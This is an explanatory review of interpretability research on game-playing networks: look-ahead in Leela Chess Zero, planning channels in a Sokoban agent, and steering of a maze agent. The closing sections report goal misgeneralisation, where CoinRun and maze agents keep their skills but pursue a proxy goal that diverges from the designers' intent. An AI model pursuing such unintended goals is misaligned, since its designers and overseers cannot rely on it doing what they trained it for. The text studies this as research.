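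Newer dictionaries come with more thorough checks. Jiao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features for each of the two transformer blocks in Maia-2. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions largely preserved the network's moves and win forecasts at every skill level. Because a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features mean anything in chess, they also measured how well single features matched 93 known concepts, 64 of which record only where pieces stand. *Playing Dumb* takes this kind of check from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which used models trained on board games because the games' concepts are easy to label. The check is of limited use for finding new concepts, because a feature for an idea that people don't have would match none of the labels.

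A dictionary may also add nothing to what the network's individual channels already show. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which studies an agent for a box-pushing puzzle, each interpretable feature from the autoencoders was already present in a single channel. The features for the agent's actions were less accurate than those channels, by 5.9% on average. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had more success with a small agent that must work out which shapes belong in which buckets. Its features captured the agent's strategy of trying a bucket and switching if that failed, but the researchers knew the hidden rules in advance. There seems to be no comparable published dictionary for KataGo or another leading Go network.

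### Been Kim on learning from machines

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the grandmaster study, argues that interpretability should do more than explain machines using ideas people already have. The study divides knowledge into human knowledge, machine knowledge, and their overlap. Most research stays in the overlap, but Kim wants to teach people the part found only in machines. She draws on the zone of proximal development, a term from education for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. This is one reason the study chose grandmasters, who might need only a few examples. Teaching with puzzles avoids having to put the concepts into words.

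The journalist Grace Huckins discusses this work in a book excerpt that MIT Technology Review published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Kim feels some urgency because she has young children and wants them to keep their agency and the satisfaction of understanding something deeply. The excerpt reports that the grandmasters' comments suggested some explicit understanding of AlphaZero's ideas, but that it is hard to tell how complete that understanding was. A player can find the right move from a vague sense of what AlphaZero would play, and nobody has a full statement of the concept to check the player's account against.

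According to the excerpt, the approach is unlikely to work as well outside chess. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they could use but not fully explain to their colleagues.

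## Look-ahead inside a chess network, and why the move can still be wrong

Schut and colleagues compared lines of play from AlphaZero's search. A network that evaluates a position only once can't try out moves. It may still have learned to look a few moves ahead as the position passes through its layers, or it may rely entirely on rules of thumb about the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in a Leela Chess Zero network with its search switched off. Such networks play well even without search; a bot that uses only the policy of a slightly smaller one has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

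### A token for every square

This version of Leela is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has 768 activations, which 15 layers update in turn. The layers are numbered 0 to 14.

Each layer has two steps. In the first, *attention heads* move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs), which sets how much information the first square takes from the second. Each layer has 24 heads, and the whole network has 360. In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each square separately.

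The policy head scores a move using the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves on the squares involved, which gave them specific squares to examine. A single attention head can carry information across the whole board in one layer, while AlphaZero needs several blocks to do this. A researcher can switch off that connection by changing a single number.

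### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Many chess positions don't call for look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, in which only one move keeps the solver's advantage, and applied three filters:

- A much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The full network gives each of those moves at least 50%.
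- The weaker network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line is more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count both sides' moves, so the rook move is the third.

### Patching the square of a future move

Activation patching needs a second position that closely resembles the first. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes to the position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network. The idea is that only a fairly sophisticated computation would be affected by such a change.

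Jenner and colleagues then copied one square's activations in one layer from the altered position into the network's run on the original position. They measured the effect on the log-odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would take a move from 50% to about 13%, or from 90% to 58%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

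In the knight puzzle, the program had altered the square h6. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, because the alteration had not yet influenced much else. In the middle layers, patching h4 had the largest effect, and this is where the rook gives mate two moves later. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands and where the policy head reads the move. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same sequence.

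The squares of the opponent's reply didn't stand out in this way, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and a network that failed to account for the opponent's best defence would have no basis for rating the first move lower.

### The head that links the third move to the first

Some part of the network has to carry the information from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched whole attention heads, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest attention weight was the one that moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

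They set only that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%. That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, and setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect. In most of the puzzles, though, the drop was smaller, so the network may not have needed this connection there.

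A second group of heads makes it less likely that h4 matters because the network has memorised a mating pattern that happens to include it. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the network represents a future rook move to h4, the rook heads should carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would then attack. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would arrive there. They left the connection to the square the piece would come from intact, so the network could still represent the move itself.

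In 60% of puzzles with more than three moves, this cut the log-odds of the right move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, made little difference. The network was therefore using what a piece could do from a square it had not reached. Even a memorised pattern such as "a rook arriving here attacks the king", which might use the same connections, would be a short piece of look-ahead.

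Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, copying the way an attention head compares two squares. Given the square t where the first move lands, it scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third move:

score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t)

Here h_y and h_t are the activations of the two squares, and U and V are matrices learned in training. The formula omits a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. After layer 12, the probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Accuracy would be lower for ordinary positions, where there is often no single best continuation to predict.

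Jenner and colleagues found similar results for the value head when they repeated the interventions and measured the log-odds of winning instead of the log-odds of the right move. The third move's square again stood out, as did another attention head, L14H3. The policy and value heads share the network's 15 layers, so look-ahead that affects the choice of move can also raise or lower the value estimate.

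The filters limit how widely these findings apply. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles, where zeroing the special weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The network may have mechanisms that deal mainly with sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several.

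### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied both questions in the same network. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In "112" puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one, as in the knight puzzle. In "123" puzzles, all three moves land on different squares.

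The square of the fifth move had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere new. It had almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the player's fifth move lands on the square of the opponent's fourth. Cruz found that the effect of the third move's square depended on the puzzle group in much the same way, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. The head L12H12 was most important in 112 puzzles and in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, mattered more in longer lines without a mate.

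Cruz reports look-ahead of up to seven moves, but this count also includes both sides' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. A probe predicted the seventh move's square only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. The evidence for look-ahead to the fifth move is much stronger.

To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz selected 609 positions with two roughly equal first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about a half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This would be expected if the network evaluates both moves partly by what they lead to, and it is the closest thing to an internal search in these studies. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

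### Reading the policy at every layer

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so they couldn't see what happens to look-ahead when the network plays the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) studies those cases in the same network. Its main tool is the *logit lens*, which feeds the activations of a middle layer into the policy head to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there.

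Each layer in Leela rescales its activations after every step, and the policy head was trained on activations that had been through all the rescaling. To apply the policy head to an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the remaining layers with their attention and feed-forward outputs set to zero, but keep the rescaling. They train nothing, whereas some other versions of the lens train a translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide any difference between that layer's output and the final one.

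They held a tournament between the policies from different layers, each playing its top move:

| Policy read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final output | 2268 |

The overall rise shows that the lens picks up something real. The weakness of the middle layers may mean that they contain little useful knowledge, or that the policy head decodes them poorly because it was trained only on the last layer's activations.

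The network's top-ranked move can change several times between layers in a single puzzle. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving mate with a rook on h6. The knight move first ranks highest at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. At layers 9 and 10, the top move is a queen check that loses the queen, with nearly 50%. At layer 12, it is the rook move to h6 (52%), the third move of the solution played too early. The knight move ranks highest again at layer 13, with 49%, and ends at 87.5%.

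### Forgotten puzzles

Sometimes a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases *forgotten puzzles*. They applied the earlier study's filters but looked for forgotten puzzles. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. Forgetting is less common in a more general set of 10,000 puzzles. The network solves 88.6% of that set, and their figures imply that about 450 of the puzzles are forgotten.

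In the main example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force mate on the next move. The network instead retreats the queen to c8.

| Policy read from | Capture on f1 | Three other queen captures | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 52.3% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 43.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 29.8% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 5.9% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
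| Final output | 5.8% | 0.6% | 37.0% |

The first row shows why a correct move in a middle layer doesn't prove look-ahead. At layer 0 the network can hardly have calculated a mate, yet nearly all of the probability is on queen captures, both good and bad. A crude bias toward captures would "solve" many puzzles of this kind. By layer 12, however, the capture on f1 has a much higher probability than the other three, so the network has somehow distinguished between them.

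Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. In the f1 example, setting the one weight in L12H12 to zero cut the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

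A stricter test is whether look-ahead produced the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from the top rank in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other connection in that head. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the equivalent control. These figures are lower bounds, since the information may take other routes. They don't show how many of the remaining correct moves came from look-ahead and how many from a preference for checks and captures.

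In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step can displace it. Someone who found L12H12 active in the f1 position and predicted the capture from it would have been wrong. The mechanism affected the output, but other parts of the network had more influence on the move.

### Value estimates before and after the move

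In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a higher chance of winning for the player after the right move than after the move the policy chose. In the f1 example, it estimates Black's chance of winning at 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the queen retreats.

The value head's high estimate is for the position after the right move, while the policy head has to choose a move in the puzzle position itself. In the puzzle position, the value head also misses the win, giving Black only a 1.4% chance. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the average estimated chance of winning is 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it. For solved puzzles, it is already 63.0% before the move.

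The low estimates make sense because the value head forecasts the agent's own games. Its estimate for a position s should therefore be close to the average of its estimates after each possible move m, weighted by the policy:

V(s) ≈ Σ p(m|s) · V(position after m)

Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side for the forgotten puzzles and got an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The two figures agree less closely for single positions. In the f1 example, the capture alone contributes 0.058 × 99.8%, or about 5.8%, already more than the direct estimate of 1.4%.

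A person who reads only the value estimate in the puzzle position would conclude that Black is lost, even though Black has a forced mate. They would find the win if they played each legal move and read the value estimate after it. Jenner and colleagues note that an agent that chooses its moves this way plays better than one that relies on the policy alone, though it has to run the network once for every legal move.

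### Was the network trained to play this way?

The policy head is trained to copy the search's visits rather than to solve puzzles, so its wrong moves might be the ones it was trained to give. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution.

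These positions probably never came up in training, so the network has to apply what it learned from others, and what works in most positions fails in these. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points overall. But measured against the training target, the policy at layer 13 is better than the final one in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, compared with only 7.3% of solved ones.

### Steering against safe play

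In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the solution involves a sacrifice, and about three quarters of the right moves are checks. In 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers generally favored safe play.

They measured this with Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated how much a concept's score would change on average if the layer's policy chose the move:

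Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

In 10,000 positions from games between engines, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The early and middle layers put more weight on attacking.

To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, they steered the network. For each concept, they found the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase Δc in the final policy, then pushed the activations of all 64 squares along or against it. The best result came from reducing the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before most of the forgetting happens. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that hadn't been used to choose it.

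Steering raised the solve rate on the general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues also tried 50 random directions, tuned in the same way, which had far less effect. They then checked whether the direction merely represented a preference for captures, checks, sacrifices or noisy moves in general. Concepts more closely tied to such moves did tend to steer better, but "opponent threats" had a larger effect than that link would predict.

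This is good evidence that caution contributes to the forgetting, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause, because with the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The network had no solution to forget in those puzzles, so part of the gain must come from a general push towards aggression. Aggression helps in puzzles because the winning moves are often sacrifices and checks. In an ordinary game, a player who worries less about the opponent's threats may well do worse.

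The push was also large, at half the typical length of the activations. The result shows that changing the network's priorities can restore the move, but it doesn't show which weights normally suppress it. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of how the network implements the preference.

### Other networks

Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in the other Leela networks they examined, which differ in size and come from several generations of training. The patching, ablation and steering experiments all used one network, so nobody yet knows whether a preference for safe play explains the forgetting in the others.

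Even within one network, a mechanism may not always be located where researchers found it. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, which, like Maia-2, takes the player's rating as an input. Litman ablated each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. For each move, Litman calculated the average layer of the heads, weighting each head by how much its removal changed the move's score.

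As the rating rose, the computation moved deeper into the network, although the weights stayed the same. Its average depth shifted by 0.88 of a layer, in an eight-layer network, for knight moves that attack king and queen at once, and by about half a layer for forks by other pieces. Growing confidence in the move doesn't fully explain the shift, because outright blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer deeper while becoming less likely. A map of the heads used for forks at a rating of 700 would therefore be somewhat inaccurate at 2500.

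### What search repairs

In normal use, Leela searches before it moves, and the search corrects most of these errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions, or nodes, in its search tree. They also ran a version that takes its policy from layer 13 but keeps the normal value head. The table gives the percentage of forgotten puzzles in which each version played the right first move:

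| Nodes | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because it plays the right move on its internal board, and the value head can then rate the resulting position as good. The move's low policy probability only delays this, but the delay can use many nodes. With 32 nodes, the normal engine does only slightly better than the layer-13 version with 8.

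Always using the earlier policy would be a poor remedy, because on the puzzles that the normal network solves, the layer-13 version finds the right move only 76.7% of the time with a single node. With 8 nodes, it finds the right move 98.6% of the time. An agent that plays without search has to choose between these two kinds of error, while an agent that searches a few dozen nodes largely avoids both.

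Search can't correct every mistake, because it depends on the value head. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, even the long search used for training didn't choose the solution, although the move wins according to Stockfish. In most of these puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move as lost, so the search soon turns to other moves.

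## Plans and goals in agents that play mazes and puzzles

Leela's network looks ahead a few moves, and Leela normally runs an explicit search as well. Some puzzles need plans of dozens of moves, and agents can learn to solve them without a search procedure. In one such agent, researchers have worked out how the network builds a route, abandons it and picks another, in more detail than anyone has managed for chess. But experiments with mazes and video games have shown that an agent's route doesn't always reveal what it is trying to reach.

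### Sokoban and thinking time

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost a small amount with every step. It had no built-in way to simulate the effects of a push.

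The network, DRC(3,3), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of activations for every square. Three layers update this memory in turn, and the network makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an older agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%.

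Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agent gained only computing time. On harder levels, which a smaller agent had failed ten times in a row, its success rate rose by about 5%. A network whose memory was not laid out like the board didn't improve. Guez and colleagues judge planning by an agent's behaviour, so they count this gain as a sign of planning. But the agent might also have improved just because its memory needs a few steps to settle when a level begins.

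### Reading the route from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside their own DRC(3,3) agent. They defined two concepts for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". They took the correct labels from what the agent went on to do.

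Each linear probe received only one layer's 32 activations for one square. The probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board, but this control is rather weak because the raw data for a square show only what is on it, while its activations can draw on the whole board. More tellingly, when Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets.

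The arrows also changed from tick to tick. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network started with a direct path that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the trend over 1,000 episodes. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes became better at predicting its later moves.

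To test whether the agent follows this plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They steered the agent by adding the probe's "never" direction to the activations of squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random directions of similar size:

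| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results with random directions vary widely for the agent's own route. At layer 3, their standard deviation is 37.9 points over five attempts, so at least one set of random directions must have worked in more than 60% of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can send the agent the other way. The result for boxes at layer 3 is more convincing, because random directions hardly ever worked there.

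### Channels that hold a path

The probes turned out to be unnecessary. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the DRC(3,3) network from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found that individual channels already show the plan. A channel for "box right", for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by eye:

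| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Path of the agent, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. It stores the second push in a long-term channel until the first push ends, then moves it to a short-term one.

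Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values that the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute these channels from the current board. The success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% with a random 37 of the path channels. They also edited channels to make the agent play a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels, compared with 82.5% for probes, and 53.2% of the time with the agent channels, compared with 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

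### How the network builds and drops a path

Each path is visible in the channels, so researchers can read the weights connecting the channels as steps of an algorithm. These weights form kernels, 3 × 3 grids that compute each square's new activation from its neighbours.

1. **Start.** Kernels that read the board activate a few path squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extend.** Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner. Because they are weaker, paths tend to go straight on when they can.
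3. **Stop.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which prevent the path from growing through them.
4. **Choose.** Where two short-term paths compete for a square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The extension kernels also remove bad paths. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target reaches a fork and continues straight, because the kernels that extend paths straight ahead are stronger. It turns at a wall and then hits another wall. The negative activation there spreads back along the path and weakens it as far as the fork, where the alternative branch grows and meets the path coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

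They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when a path was fading next to a negative square. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where paths also fade because they lose to competing paths. To test the fourth step, they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

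### What a path is worth

A path's activation also works as a rough score. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the kernels spread both effects along the path. The network then follows the path with the highest activation. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this score to an action value, except that it doesn't account for the path's length. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points per step, so a longer route was worth less, but the path channels don't subtract this penalty. The network still usually takes the shorter route because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one connects first.

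To check this, the researchers used a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and set the network's memory so that both were two squares short of connecting. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. They tested only one level, but they had predicted the outcome from the mechanism, and ordinary levels would rarely reveal it. They also say the value head likely estimates the remaining penalty by counting the active squares in the path channels.

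### Plans that fade on large boards

The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Its last layers accept only that size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced them with a small probe that picks the same move as those layers 77.9% of the time. With the probe, the network solved a zigzag level on boards up to 15 × 15 and failed on anything larger. It failed on a 40 × 40 board because the activation in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the two ends of the plan never met.

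In a simplified model, each new square on a path gets 0.8 times the activation of the one before, so 11% of the original activation is left after 10 squares and 0.1% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, which leaves 29% after 30 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, and the activation grows with distance. In the real network, activation can't exceed 1, but too large a factor could still stop it from fading on bad paths.

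Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2. Without retraining, the network then solved the zigzag level on boards up to 25 × 25 and a level with dead ends on boards up to 40 × 40. This repair depended on knowing which weights maintain the plan, and multiplying all the weights worked less well. The paper's main text gives the factor for a 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on a board that size, unable to drop a bad path.

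### How much of the network this explains

The labels cover 75 of the 96 channels, but they are approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the board's contents and the later moves. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the box channels and about 0.5 with the agent channels. The analysis also mostly leaves out the cell state, one part of the memory, even though replacing it with its average cut the success rate by 21%.

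Some of the agent's behaviour has no explanation yet. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, then returns to the first, and the algorithm doesn't predict when it will switch. A small change to a seemingly irrelevant obstacle can also change which path the agent takes. A stricter test of the account would be to write the four steps as a program and compare its moves with the network's.

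The account seems to hold for more than one network. An automatic version of the labelling found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random weights, and most of these networks had the same kind of competition between directions. It is unknown whether a different design, such as a transformer, would learn the same algorithm.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

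The Sokoban agent's indifference to path length is a harmless mismatch between the reward and what the network computes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) set out to produce more serious mismatches in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but gets little reward because it pursues a different goal.

Their formal definition compares two probabilities for the path an agent takes: one under a mix of policies that each pursue some goal, and one under a mix of policies that pursue none. If the first is higher and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. A path on which the agent got stuck after its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical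 in larger games, so there they judged by what the agents did:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | One yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
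| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The levels were again randomly generated, so the agents could not rely on memorised routes. In the last game, only opening a chest earned a reward. Collecting every key made sense when keys were scarce, but half of the keys in the test were useless. The agent's behaviour in the maze with a line is a failure only if the designer meant "line" and not "yellow", because the training reward fitted both.

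In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent run past it much less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. More variety was needed in the maze, where the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over a fairly large area in training.

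### Actor and critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, using 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic in the RL vision study did respond to coin-like shapes, so the response to coins may vary between agents.

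The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the policy had favored the same position, the agent would have stayed there or come back. But in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right, so the peak in the value estimate never predicted where it would stop.

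Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall. A simpler reading is that the critic was forecasting reward, as it was trained to do, because in training a nearby wall meant that reward was about to arrive. Its high estimate there doesn't have to reflect a goal. Under either reading, nothing keeps the actor and critic consistent once training ends.

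### Redirecting the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In the agent's training mazes, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere and collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple formula based on three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

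About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels were active where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from other mazes and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed at the point where the two routes part. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

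Next, in mazes without cheese, they set a single activation in one channel to a high value, as if there were cheese at that point. The agent often went there. But the edit worked poorly for squares far from the usual path to the top right corner, and the agent sometimes ignored it, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

Mini and colleagues measured reliability as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the moves on the shortest route to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step would follow a ten-step route without deviating only about 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 about 2.6%, but it could still arrive after a detour, so these averages are not success rates. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have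 other ways of tracking cheese.

These edits may not change the agent's goal. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. The edits seem to change where the network registers cheese rather than how strongly it prefers cheese to the corner.

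### Could inspection have shown the goal in advance?

The agent's behaviour in the training levels could not have shown which goal it had learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*, meaning that two goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training and to different behaviour afterwards. Agents with these two goals would still differ somewhere in their weights, so inspecting the weights might reveal the goal even though observing behaviour during training cannot.

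Inspecting an agent only on training levels leaves the same ambiguity. If the cheese is always in the corner, a channel that tracks the cheese looks the same as one that tracks the corner. Langosco and colleagues' saliency maps of their critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which leaves both goals possible. Probing for the distance to the goal wouldn't help either. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that in one maze a flexible probe could recover this distance almost perfectly from both a learned representation and a random one.

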